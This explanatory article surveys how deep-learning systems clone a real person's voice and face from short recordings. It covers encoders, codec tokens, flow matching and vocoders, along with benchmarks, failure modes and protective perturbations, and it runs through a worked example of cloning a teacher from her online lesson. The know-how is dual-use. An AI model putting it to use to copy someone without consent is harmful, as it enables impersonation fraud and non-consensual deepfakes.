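# Voice and Likeness Cloning with Deep Learning: How Replicas of People Are Made and What Harm They Do

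## What a replica of a person is and how it is learned

A replica of a person is a recording or software system that imitates a particular real person, with or without their consent. It may be a single audio clip or a program that answers questions in the person's voice. It copies the person's likeness, meaning the features others recognise them by, above all the face, body and voice. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular speaker. Engineers now make replicas with deep learning, a family of methods in which software learns its behaviour from large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

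A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording, made or altered with deep learning, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Most replicas produce deepfakes, but a program that imitates only someone's writing style does not, because it produces no images, video or sound. Both terms apply regardless of intent, so they cover a voice clone that a patient orders before losing her voice to surgery as well as one made by a swindler. The definition in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act differs slightly, covering AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles existing people, things, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". It therefore includes a convincing fake photograph of a real bridge on fire but excludes an imitation too crude to fool anyone.

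A replica starts from a reference recording, which is audio, a photograph or video of a real person. Wholly invented faces and voices do not, although writers on the subject do not always make this distinction. *Deepfake Forensics Adapter* (2026), a paper on detection, lists the making of completely fictional faces among the kinds of deepfake, while *Only Train Once* (2026) contrasts it with manipulations that start from a specific identity. The same software can often do both jobs. For example, the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of speech models from the Chinese company Alibaba that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio or create a new one from a written description. When a reference recording is used, the output can impersonate a real person, whose consent is at issue.

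### From a video to a replica

Suppose a teacher posted a ten-minute lesson online in which she talks to the camera. Turning that video into a replica of her involves five stages: collecting recordings of her, converting them into numbers, conditioning a generator on those numbers, rendering sound or pictures, and delivering the result.

Collecting the data takes one download. The lesson contains ten minutes of speech and, at 25 frames a second, 15,000 pictures of her. Poor sound quality is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports tests on real recordings with noise or echo. On those with echo, its model scored 74 out of 100 on an automatic measure of speaker similarity, compared with 63 for the largest Qwen3-TTS cloning model from six months earlier.

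The second stage needs a neural network, a very large formula that multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curved function to each sum, and repeats these steps over many layers. Engineers find good weights by training the network. They give it an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. An encoder is a network that turns a recording or picture into a more compact or more useful set of numbers, and a decoder is one that turns such numbers back into sound or pictures.

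An encoder can condense a whole clip into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items get similar lists. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, trained an encoder at Google on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people. They trained it only to place clips of the same speaker close together and clips of different speakers far apart. It converts a clip of any length into 256 numbers. Nobody had labelled pitch or accent in the data, so the encoder learned to capture whatever helped to tell speakers apart. Two different sentences from the teacher's lesson should give nearly the same 256 numbers.

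Other encoders keep the sequence of events. They compress each short slice of sound into codec tokens, which are entries from a fixed set of codes. One version of Qwen3-TTS uses 12.5 slices a second and 16 codes per slice, so the whole lesson becomes 120,000 codes.

The next component is the generator, a network that produces new data of the kind it was trained on. Conditioning the generator means supplying extra numbers that narrow down its output, in this case a new text and the teacher's embedding or codes. Many generators are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* for translating between languages. A transformer uses attention, which means that for each item in a sequence, the network computes how much weight to give every other relevant item and blends them in those proportions. In Qwen3-TTS, the items represent pieces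 of text and slices of sound, and the network predicts each slice from what precedes it, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. It learned to do this from more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, or about 570 years of audio. The teacher's ten minutes of speech only specify which voice the network should produce and do not train it further.

Rendering turns the generator's compact output into something people can hear or see. In some systems a plain decoder is enough. Others generate by removing noise, and *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a survey of methods for filling gaps in medical scans, sets out the standard recipe. During training, engineers spoil a real example little by little:

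xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here xₜ is the example after t steps, ε is fresh random noise and βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise to add. With β at 0.01 throughout, a thousand steps leave less than 1% of the original signal. The network learns to undo one step at a time. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture or sound, and conditioning steers it towards a particular face or voice. Flow matching is a related method in which the network learns the direction to move in at each step from noise to data.

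An older technique, the generative adversarial network, trains two networks against each other. One generates fakes, the other learns to distinguish them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. According to *Stable Video-Driven Portraits* (2025), this approach long dominated portrait animation before methods based on removing noise provided an alternative.

The last stage, delivery, can be as simple as sending a file. It can also happen live, since the fastest version of Qwen3-TTS produces its first sound after 97 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a telephone call.

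### Who is speaking, what is said and how

The teacher's lesson contains three kinds of information: who is speaking, the words she says, and how she says them. Her identity shows mainly in timbre, the quality that makes one voice differ from another at the same pitch and loudness. Prosody, the way she says the words, consists of rhythm, stress, pitch movement and pauses. Her picture divides similarly into the face itself, the mouth shapes that the words require, and her expressions and movements.

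Cloning a voice means keeping the speaker the same while changing the words. Unlike a recording, a replica is useful to the speaker or to a swindler because it can produce sentences the speaker never recorded. The system therefore needs a description of the speaker that stays the same whatever the words are. Voice conversion, a related technique, keeps the words of an existing utterance and changes the speaker. For faces, *Why Fake?* (2026) explains that a face swap replaces the identity and keeps the pose and expression, while face reenactment keeps the identity and takes the motion from someone else.

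In *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026) tested whether the ingredients can be separated. They encoded audiobook speech in various ways and trained a generator to rebuild speech from each encoding alone, with no other clue to the speaker. Then they compared the rebuilt speech with the original. They compared speaker identity using the equal error rate of a voice check, which is the error rate at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common. A rate of 50% means that the check does no better than chance.

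| Encoding | Word errors | Equal error rate for the speaker | Correlation of pitch movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of HuBERT, a network trained on speech without transcripts | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.94 |
| 256 codes from a network trained to transcribe speech | 2.7% | 46.6% | 0.33 |

The transcription codes keep nearly all the words but make the speaker almost unrecognisable. Separating the words from the speaker required both training on transcripts and compressing the network's output into codes, because the output just before compression still revealed the speaker, with an equal error rate of 8.6%. Some pitch movement always remained, since the words themselves constrain the melody of a sentence. These measurements are lower bounds on how much speaker information the codes retain, because a better generator might recover traces that this one missed, though tripling the generator's size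 changed little.

Prosody complicates cloning because it depends partly on the speaker and partly on the sentence. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, describe cloning as drawing speech *y* from a distribution π(*y* | *x*, *a*), where *x* is the new text and *a* is the reference recording. The recording contains both the speaker's identity and the prosody of one particular occasion, so a flat reference tends to give flat speech even when the text calls for alarm or joy. Hu and colleagues want the recording to determine who is speaking and the text to determine the delivery. That is sensible for an audiobook, but it loses part of the likeness when the aim is to copy a person. People who know the teacher recognise her by her pauses as well as her timbre, and Jia and colleagues suspected that lost habits of prosody were one reason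 their clones of unfamiliar speakers sounded less like the originals.

Independent testing suggests that prosody still lags. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other cloning systems on read, meeting, emotional and air-traffic-control speech. Qwen3-TTS led on intelligibility but trailed on prosody. The type of speech accounted for four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system, so a good score on calmly read sentences is a poor guide to how the teacher's clone would sound in an argument.

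### From one model per person to zero-shot cloning

The word "deepfake" came into use before copying became this easy. It comes from a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes", a play on "deep learning" and "fake", and who posted sexual videos with celebrities' faces put onto performers' bodies. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the Reddit forum devoted to such videos to 2 November 2017. The journalist Samantha Cole wrote about the user on 11 December 2017, a hashtag appeared two days later, and by 24 January 2018 Cole was using the word as a common noun, according to the word history *deepfake* (2026) on Wordorigins.org. In the meantime, members of the forums had built FakeApp, a program that let people without technical training make the videos, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* (2018).

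Early face swaps of this sort required training for each person. Speech models did too, and their training was more demanding. Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* that a model of a single speaker needed roughly 20 hours of recordings, more than 100 times the length of the teacher's lesson.

The way out was to share most of the work among speakers. Arık and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, wrote speech as *f*(*t*; *W*, *e*), where *t* is the text, *W* the weights common to all speakers and *e* a short embedding for one of them. Once many speakers' recordings have fixed *W*, a newcomer needs only a suitable *e*, or a small correction to *W*. Arık and colleagues compared several ways of finding these:

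| Method | Time to clone a new voice | Numbers stored per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole model on the person's recordings | 0.5 to 5 minutes | about 25 million |
| Fine-tune only the embedding | about 8 hours | 128 |
| Compute the embedding with a separate encoder | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 512 |

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, gave slightly more natural speech and a slightly closer likeness than the encoder did, but it also needed transcripts, which the encoder did not. The encoder performs zero-shot cloning, which copies a person who was not in the training data from a short reference recording, without further training. The survey *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) reserves "few-shot" for fine-tuning on a few seconds to five minutes of audio, on the grounds that more is hard to obtain in real life. The teacher has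 published ten minutes, twice that limit.

In 2018, cloned voices were less convincing when the speaker was not in the training data. Jia and colleagues asked listeners to rate speaker similarity from 1 to 5, and clones of speakers in the training data scored 4.22, while clones of new speakers scored 3.28. Real recordings of the same person scored 4.67 and those of two different people of the same sex scored 2.25, which puts the clones of new speakers a little under halfway between a different person and the real speaker. Jia and colleagues also concluded that zero-shot cloning requires training on thousands of speakers, because the encoder needs enough variety in its training data to represent a new voice. Larger collections of speech later improved the method, and by January 2026 Qwen3-TTS needed only three seconds of speech to clone a voice.

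Cloning a face also came to require less material. *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (2019) describes a system that learned from videos of many speakers and could then animate a new person from a handful of photographs, or passably from one. Later face-swapping models could also handle people outside their training data. The amount of material a person has published therefore affects their risk of being cloned much less than it once did, because a short clip can be enough to copy their voice and a single photograph can be enough to copy their face.

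### A literature about deception

Research on deepfakes still reflects the word's origins. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) reviewed 826 peer-reviewed papers published since 2017 and found an explicit or implied definition in 659. Of these, 94.7% included deceptive intent and 16.7% included non-deceptive uses. Some papers counted towards both, and only 5.3% dealt with non-deceptive uses alone. Invented identities appeared in 5.9%.

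The exact percentages call for some caution. Liu and colleagues took the 1,000 results that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant out of 17,200, kept the papers in English, and used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to extract and sort the definitions. They checked by hand 120 papers where the model's reasoning and answer disagreed, but some odd entries remained. For example, the appendix lists a 2019 paper about machine-written text comments under the transfer of one person's identity to another. Liu and colleagues also see growing recognition of beneficial uses, but their figures only weakly support this. Papers that mention any non-deceptive use made up 17.4% in 2018–2019 (of only 23 papers), 9.5% in 2020–2021 and 19.1% in 2022–2024. The overall imbalance is still far too large for sorting errors to explain.

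The 94.7% figure is a share of papers, so it does not measure how many deepfakes deceive anyone or how often fraud or abuse occurs. The search term also affected the result, because engineers who build clones for willing users tend to publish under other names, such as speaker adaptation, zero-shot text-to-speech or talking-head generation. A reader who searches for "deepfake" to judge a clone made with the person's consent will find many papers on attacks and detectors but few on how such arrangements turn out, and this scarcity is not evidence that they turn out well or badly.

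## How a voice is copied from a recording

A voice-cloning program usually combines three networks: a speaker encoder, a generator, and a vocoder, which turns the generator's output into sound. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) present this as the standard pipeline in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. Some systems merge two of these networks into one that does both jobs.

### Describing the speaker

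To train a speaker encoder, engineers need recordings labelled by speaker but no transcripts. They feed in several clips from each of many people, and the encoder converts every clip into an embedding. They average each person's embeddings to get a centre for that person, then compare every clip with all the centres using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of both lists, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8).

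One common training loss, for a clip with embedding e from speaker j, is

L = −log [ exp(w · cos(e, cⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(w · cos(e, cₖ)) ]

where cₖ is the centre for speaker k and w is a scale that the encoder also learns. Suppose there are ten speakers, w is 10, and a clip scores 0.7 with its own speaker's centre and 0.2 with each of the others. The fraction is then 0.94 and the loss 0.06. If the clip scored only 0.4 with its own centre, the loss would be 0.80. Reducing the loss therefore moves clips of one person together and clips of different people apart.

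Researchers use the same formula to judge a finished clone. They encode the clone and a real recording, and report the cosine as speaker similarity, sometimes multiplied by 100. The number means little unless one knows which encoder produced it. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, scored the same clones with three encoders, using 674 sentences in the voices of 30 native English speakers:

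| Cloning system | ECAPA-TDNN encoder | WavLM encoder | Resemblyzer encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndexTTS2 | 0.695 | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-TTS (1.7 billion weights) | 0.674 | 0.938 | 0.839 |
| XTTS-v2 | 0.575 | 0.923 | 0.816 |

Of the three systems, IndexTTS2 has the highest similarity score when two of the encoders are used to measure it, and the lowest when WavLM is used. A similarity of 0.9 in one paper and 0.7 in another may therefore come from equally good clones if the papers used different encoders.

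An embedding also carries information unrelated to the speaker's identity. *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from the San Francisco company Zyphra whose encoder produces 2,048 numbers per recording. Those numbers also reflected the recording's length, its background noise, the words and the placement of pauses. During training, the engineers had no labelled pairs of recordings and computed each embedding from the same clip that the generator was learning to reproduce. The generator could therefore lower its error by using the words and pauses encoded in the embedding, which doesn't help it produce a sentence the speaker never said.

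Their remedy was linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical method. Given recordings labelled by speaker, it looks for directions w that make the ratio

(wᵀ S_B w) / (wᵀ S_W w)

as large as possible, where S_B measures the spread between speakers and S_W the spread among recordings of the same speaker. Clark and colleagues kept 1,024 such directions. In the first of two equally long stages of voice training, they also computed the embedding from a random part of each clip and ignored the generator's errors on that part. Without the projection, the generator came to rely on the shortcut before it had learned to clone well.

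*MiniMax-Speech* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a different method, in which the speaker encoder is trained together with the generator. During training, the encoder receives a different clip from the one the generator has to produce. An encoder built to verify speakers only has to tell people apart, so it can miss details the generator needs to make a voice sound right. Joint training also exposes the encoder to all 32 of the system's languages. According to the report, this design produced a closer likeness and clearer words than a fixed encoder did.

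### Turning sound into tokens

A sound file stores a waveform, a long list of air-pressure measurements. Google's WaveNet showed in 2016 that a neural network could generate convincing waveforms directly, but the sequences are very long, at 24,000 or more measurements a second. Many current systems instead predict codec tokens, which a later step converts into a waveform.

The codec's encoder turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers, and a quantiser replaces that list with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed table learned in training. A single table would be too coarse, so codecs use residual quantisation, in which the first codebook gives a rough approximation, the second approximates the remaining error, and so on. For example, if the list is the single number 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the nearest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. In a second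 codebook with −2, 0 and 2, the nearest entry is 2, which leaves 0.3. In a third with −0.4, 0 and 0.4, the nearest is 0.4. The codec stores only the positions of these three entries, and the decoder looks up the entries and adds them to get 7.4.

A codec might divide sound into 75 slices a second and describe each slice with eight tokens, one from each of eight codebooks of 1,024 entries. Three seconds of the teacher's lesson would then become 225 slices, or 1,800 tokens. Picking one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so the codec uses 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits, or 6 kilobits, a second. Uncompressed 16-bit sound at 24,000 measurements a second takes 384 kilobits, 64 times as much. The codebooks hold 8,192 entries in total, which can be combined to describe about 10²⁴ different slices.

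Codecs differ considerably in how many tokens they use for the same length of audio. ZONOS2 uses the Descript Audio Codec, which has 86 slices a second and nine codes per slice, or about 2,300 tokens for three seconds. Five months later, *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that needs only 450, because its codec has 15 slices a second and ten codes per slice. One of the ten codes comes from a network that learned the patterns of speech from recordings alone.

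Using fewer tokens makes the copy poorer but the generator's task easier. When Clark and colleagues compressed real speech and decoded it again, speaker similarity to the original was 93.8 out of 100 with the Descript codec and 88.7 with their new codec. They then briefly trained the same generator with each codec. On clean recordings, it got 42% of the words wrong with the Descript codec and 4% with the new one. The short training exaggerates the gap, since ZONOS2 works well with the Descript codec after far longer training.

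### Continuing the recording

VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2023, clones a voice by continuing a recording. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward*, call it the pioneer of this approach and set out the mathematics. Let y be the text and a₁, a₂, … the successive slices of speech, each a stack of K codes. The probability of the whole utterance is a product over slices:

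p(a | y) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y)

Within each slice, the network predicts the rough first code and then the codes that refine it:

p(aₜ | …) = p(aₜ¹ | …) · ∏ₖ₌₂…K p(aₜᵏ | aₜ¹, …)

Training raises the probability that the network gives to real speech by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9.

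The network learns to clone voices because of how engineers arrange its training examples. They use the opening of each clip, perhaps three seconds, as a prompt, and train the network to predict the rest from the prompt and the text. The speaker nearly always stays the same throughout a clip, so good predictions keep the voice of the prompt. To clone the teacher's voice, a user supplies three seconds of her lesson and the text of a new sentence, and the network generates that sentence as if she had gone on to say it.

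Most systems of this kind also need a transcript of the prompt, so that the network can relate its sounds to its words. *MiniMax-Speech* and ZONOS2 can work without one because they use a speaker embedding instead of a prompt. An embedding occupies a single position in the sequence, however long the reference recording is. It also allows the delivery to vary more to suit the new text, whereas speech generated from a prompt tends to copy the prompt's rhythm. ZONOS3-Mini accepts either kind of input, so the two can be compared directly. Across 55 sets of test recordings, Clark and colleagues measured a speaker similarity of 81.2 with embeddings and 69.8 with the recording supplied as codec tokens. The word error rate was 6.7% with both. They still expect recordings to work better than embeddings in larger models, because a recording contains more information about the voice.

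Each code in a stack depends on the codes above it, so the network has to predict the codes of a slice in order. ZONOS2 does this with a delay pattern. At each step, the network predicts the first code of the current slice, the second code of the previous slice, the third code of the slice before that, and so on down to the ninth. Each code can then draw on the rougher codes of its own slice, and the network still produces nine codes per step. This delays the first complete slice by eight slices, or about 93 milliseconds.

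When a network predicts speech piece by piece, a mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it. Wang and Sun list skewed pronunciation, repeated words and distorted sound among the consequences. Usually only a word or two in a sentence goes wrong, so a single score for the whole sentence gives the network little guidance. Wang and Sun therefore scored each word by checking whether a transcription network's attention moved steadily forward through the sound and stayed concentrated on one spot for each word. Training on these scores reduced word errors in several cloning systems.

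Errors can also arise when a system processes the text. Many systems first convert spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Clark and colleagues found that one converter turned "alpharetrovirus" into "retroretrovirus" without warning. ZONOS2 skips this step and learns pronunciation from the raw characters, which became the better choice once there was enough training data.

### Filling in missing speech

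F5-TTS, an open model from 2024, works on a mel spectrogram instead of codec tokens. The spectrogram is a grid that records how much energy a sound has in each band of frequencies at each moment. In training, engineers hide a long stretch of the grid, and the network learns to fill the gap, in no fixed order, using the surrounding speech and the full transcript. To clone the teacher's voice, a user supplies a few seconds of her speech with its transcript, adds the new sentence to the transcript, and leaves an empty stretch of the grid for the network to fill.

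The network fills it by flow matching. Let x₀ be a grid of random noise and x₁ the real spectrogram. In the simplest version, a straight path joins them:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, with t running from 0 to 1

The direction of travel along this path is always x₁ − x₀. The network v receives a point on the path, the time t, and the text and visible speech, written c below. Training minimises the average squared error of its predicted direction:

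L = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

*VoiceTTA* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the loss in a more general form that also allows curved paths. For one cell of the grid, with noise 0.2 and true value 1.0, the correct direction is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.3² = 0.09. When the network generates new speech, there is no true value, so the program starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction. With ten steps and perfect predictions, the program would add 0.08 each time and go from 0.2 to 1.0.

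This method produces the whole stretch of speech at once, rather than building each sound on the previous ones as token prediction does, but it needs to know in advance how long the speech will last. *MiniMax-Speech* argues that the usual ways of setting the duration either make speech less natural or cause failures on difficult sentences. The MiniMax system therefore combines both methods. A transformer predicts 25 tokens a second, which determine the words and timing, and a flow-matching network then adds the fine detail. One version of Qwen3-TTS also works this way.

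Filling in gaps also lets a program replace a few words in a genuine recording and leave the rest untouched. Clark and colleagues adapted ZONOS3-Mini, which predicts tokens, to fill one to three gaps per recording. Transcription software got 13.6% of the words wrong in the edited recordings, compared with 10.2% when the same recordings were compressed but not edited.

### Turning the output into sound

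A mel spectrogram cannot be played directly as sound because it merges neighbouring frequencies and omits phase, the point in its cycle at which each component wave starts. A vocoder trained on many pairs of spectrograms and recordings fills in the missing information to produce audio. In systems that predict codec tokens, the codec's decoder produces the audio.

The decoder in ZONOS3-Mini, a modern vocoder, saves time by predicting the strength and phase of each frequency only 240 times a second. An inverse Fourier transform, a standard calculation, then adds the waves together to produce 44,100 measurements of the sound a second, so the network never has to work at that rate. Zyphra also provides a smaller decoder for phones and laptops, which scores about four points lower on speaker similarity.

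A vocoder cannot restore detail that the spectrogram never recorded. *MiniMax-Speech* therefore replaces the mel spectrogram with features that an encoder and a vocoder learn together, so that the encoder keeps the detail the vocoder needs. The paper reports a smaller error when waveforms are rebuilt from these features than from spectrograms.

### Fine-tuning and voice conversion

The methods described so far perform zero-shot cloning. Fine-tuning and voice conversion ask for different material and suit different purposes:

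| Method | What it needs | What it gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot cloning | Seconds of speech, sometimes with a transcript | A clone at once, able to speak any text | Loses unusual accents and habits |
| Fine-tuning | Minutes or hours of speech, usually with transcripts | A closer match of accent and style | Takes computing time for each person |
| Voice conversion | Someone else's speech and a reference recording of the target | Keeps the timing and emphasis of a live performance | Needs a performer, whose accent may remain |

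Fine-tuning can be limited to the numbers that describe the person's timbre. MiniMax offers a service that adjusts these numbers using additional recordings and leaves the generator unchanged. This resembles the embedding-only method that Arık and colleagues tested in 2018, though it starts from a far stronger generator. The teacher's ten minutes of audio would be enough for fine-tuning, but a zero-shot system would make little use of most of it.

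Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. As Sun and colleagues describe it, one network extracts what the performer says and another tool tracks the pitch. A conversion network combines both with the target's speaker embedding, and a vocoder produces the sound. The method usually transfers timbre and average prosody but not accent, so if a Scottish actor performed the speech, the copy of the teacher's voice would tend to have a Scottish accent. Researchers treat accent conversion as a separate and harder problem.

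### What current systems achieve

ZONOS2 shows the scale of recent systems. It learned from 6.2 million hours of audio, about 700 years, compared with 200,000 hours for its predecessor. The sources include podcasts, audiobooks, conversations and speech from the web. Software cut the audio into utterances, several programs transcribed each one independently, and Clark and colleagues discarded utterances whose transcripts differed too much. They tightened this rule as training went on, so the network trained first on a great variety of speech and later mainly on clean examples. The model has 8 billion weights but uses only 900 million for each step, because it sends each piece of input to one of several sub-networks.

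To compare systems, researchers usually report speaker similarity alongside the word error rate, the share of words that transcription software gets wrong when it listens to the clone. Clark and colleagues tested ZONOS2 and its rivals on the same 500 sentences of English read aloud:

| System | Word error rate | Speaker similarity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 3.5% | not given |
| Qwen3-TTS (1.7 billion weights) | 1.9% | 68.3 |
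| Cartesia Sonic 3.5, a commercial service | 2.6% | 79.9 |
| ZONOS2 | 2.8% | 78.6 |
| Inworld TTS 2, a commercial service | 3.1% | 65.8 |
| Fish S2 Pro | 3.6% | 76.9 |
| VoxCPM 2 | 4.2% | 65.2 |

Zyphra designed the test and entered its own model, ZONOS2, though it kept the test recordings out of the model's training data. ZONOS2 also does better in English than in some other languages. In its default mode, it got 15.6% of the words wrong in Mandarin and 13.2% in French, compared with about 3% for Qwen3-TTS.

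Transcripts of several cloned voices contain fewer word errors than transcripts of real people. Zyphra's announcement of its model *ZONOS2* explains that many systems learn to produce speech that is cleaner than ordinary human speech and therefore easier to transcribe. A low error rate can be a sign that the clone has lost some of the original voice's character. ZONOS2 offers a stable mode, which cleans up the voice, and an expressive mode, which also reproduces background noise and other imperfections of the reference recording.

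The experiment by Mikheev and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They added voice cloning to a model that generates video with sound, by placing the reference recording at the start of the soundtrack. The model's speech had higher speaker similarity than Qwen3-TTS's with all three encoders, but 5.8% of its words were wrong, compared with 0.7% for Qwen3-TTS. They attribute both results to the generator reconstructing fine acoustic detail instead of rendering each sentence in a clean studio voice.

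Providing a transcript of the reference recording can also make the clone sound more like the speaker but increase word errors. MiniMax tested its system on Seed-TTS-eval, an older benchmark with about 1,000 English and 2,000 Chinese samples. In English, the clone had a word error rate of 1.65% and a similarity of 0.692 without a transcript. When the system also received the recording as a prompt with its transcript, the word error rate rose to 1.90% and similarity to 0.738. Two real recordings of the same person had a similarity of 0.730. These similarity scores come from a different encoder and cannot be compared with those in the table.

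A higher similarity score does not always mean a closer match to a person's voice, because a clone can score higher than a second real recording of that person. In the tests of ZONOS3-Mini on read speech, two real recordings of one person had an average similarity of 70.7, while the clones scored 83.4 against their references. The clones probably scored higher because they also copied features of the reference recording, such as the microphone and the room. On recordings made in everyday conditions, real speech scored higher, at 79.3 against 77.3 for the clones.

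Cloning now requires little equipment. ZONOS3-Mini, a model with 886 million weights that anyone can download, generates speech in real time on a Google Pixel 9 phone and produces the first sound in under 0.8 seconds. Clark and colleagues compared it with commercial services on clean recordings in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. It scored 83.1 for similarity, against 85.0 for Cartesia Sonic 3.6 and 82.9 for ElevenLabs v4, and its word error rate of 2.55% was within half a percentage point of theirs.

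These scores look somewhat better than they should because, in the final stage of training, the engineers rewarded the model using the same transcription software and speaker encoder that they later used to grade it. The effect on likeness was small, as average similarity across all 55 test sets rose only from 79.8 to 81.2 during that stage. Word errors fell more, from 8.0% to 6.7%.

### Where cloning breaks

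Benchmarks mostly use short sentences and clean reference recordings. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 open systems under less favourable conditions, with 204 speakers and 14,370 test items. One of their measures is spectral distortion, the difference between the frequencies in a clone and those in a real recording of the same person saying the same sentence.

The clone's likeness to the speaker improved quickly as the reference recording grew from a few seconds to between 8 and 12 seconds, and only slowly after that. Three seconds is therefore enough for a recognisable clone, but not for the best one a system can make. The stronger systems kept improving with longer recordings, while some weaker ones gained almost nothing.

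Background noise in the reference recording reduced the cloned voice's likeness to the speaker more than it reduced the accuracy of the words. Jin and colleagues mixed references with ten kinds of noise, including traffic, a cafeteria and a kitchen, with the speech 10 decibels louder than the noise. About half the systems made no more word errors than they did without the noise, but many reproduced the speaker's voice less accurately. A second person talking in the background did more harm, and every system's output became less natural and less like the speaker as that person got louder. Training can reduce the problem. For ZONOS2, Clark and colleagues added noise, music and echo to some references but kept the target speech clean, so that the network learned not to reproduce these sounds.

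Some researchers use this sensitivity to protect people. Their programs add nearly inaudible changes to a recording before its owner publishes it, to try to spoil any clone made from it. In tests by Jin and colleagues, two related methods, SafeSpeech and SPEC, disrupted most of the systems. Passing a SPEC-protected recording through a standard noise-removal program restored only part of the likeness. That is encouraging, but the program was built to remove ordinary noise, so the test is weak evidence that the protection would withstand a countermeasure designed for it.

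Every system performed worse on long texts. On passages of up to four minutes, word errors and spectral distortion both rose, which suggests that the clones dropped or replaced words and that the voice drifted. The test used only 20 passages from ten speakers, which is enough to show that the problem is general but too few to rank the systems reliably. Dates, web addresses, scientific notation and mixed languages also raised the error rate of most systems, even in short passages. Scripts from fraudulent telephone calls had a smaller effect.

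A speaker's accent affects how well a system copies the voice more than whether it gets the words right. FishSpeech, one of the systems tested, got 3% of words wrong for both American and Indian speakers, but spectral distortion was 4.0 for the American voices and 5.0 for the Indian ones. Averaged over all systems, Indian-accented references gave the highest distortion of the 12 accents. Four of the accents had only one speaker each, so Jin and colleagues do not rank accents in general. A possible explanation for the pattern, from Sun and colleagues, is that a network trained to minimise its average error tends towards the average speaker. Its output can sound fully human while missing what is particular to one person. It may also pronounce common words in the right accent and rare ones in another.

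Cross-lingual cloning, in which the new text is in a language the speaker does not use in the reference, tends to keep the voice and lose some of the words. The test with 13 bilingual speakers gave these results:

| System | English reference, Mandarin text: word errors (similarity) | Mandarin reference, English text: word errors (similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 4% (0.70) | 20% (0.65) |
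| CosyVoice 2 | 9% (0.66) | 25% (0.65) |
| F5-TTS | 37% (0.67) | 12% (0.64) |
| XTTS | 22% (0.54) | 8% (0.47) |

The 20% for Qwen3-TTS has a standard error of 11 points, so a few badly failed voices may account for much of it. The 37% for F5-TTS is more certain, with a standard error of 4 points. *MiniMax-Speech* argues that a clone made without a transcript should do better here, because the generator does not have to reconcile a prompt in one language with text in another. XTTS also uses a speaker encoder, and its good English results fit that argument, but its Mandarin results do not.

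Larger systems are not always more robust. CosyVoice 2, with 639 million weights, outperformed a version of Higgs Audio with nearly 6 billion whenever the language changed. Jin and colleagues found that systems combining token prediction with flow matching were the most robust across languages, but the systems also differ in their training data, and no one has isolated the effect of the design.

Atypical speech remains difficult to clone. Xie and colleagues collected 200 recordings of accented, slurred, childish and theatrical speech and cloned them with F5-TTS and other systems. For F5-TTS, word errors rose from 2.8% with accented references to 4.6% with slurred ones, and speaker similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.55. Another system, Vevo, got 16.7% of words wrong with slurred references. These systems copy impaired speech least well, though people with speech impairments are among those with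 the most to gain from a synthetic voice.

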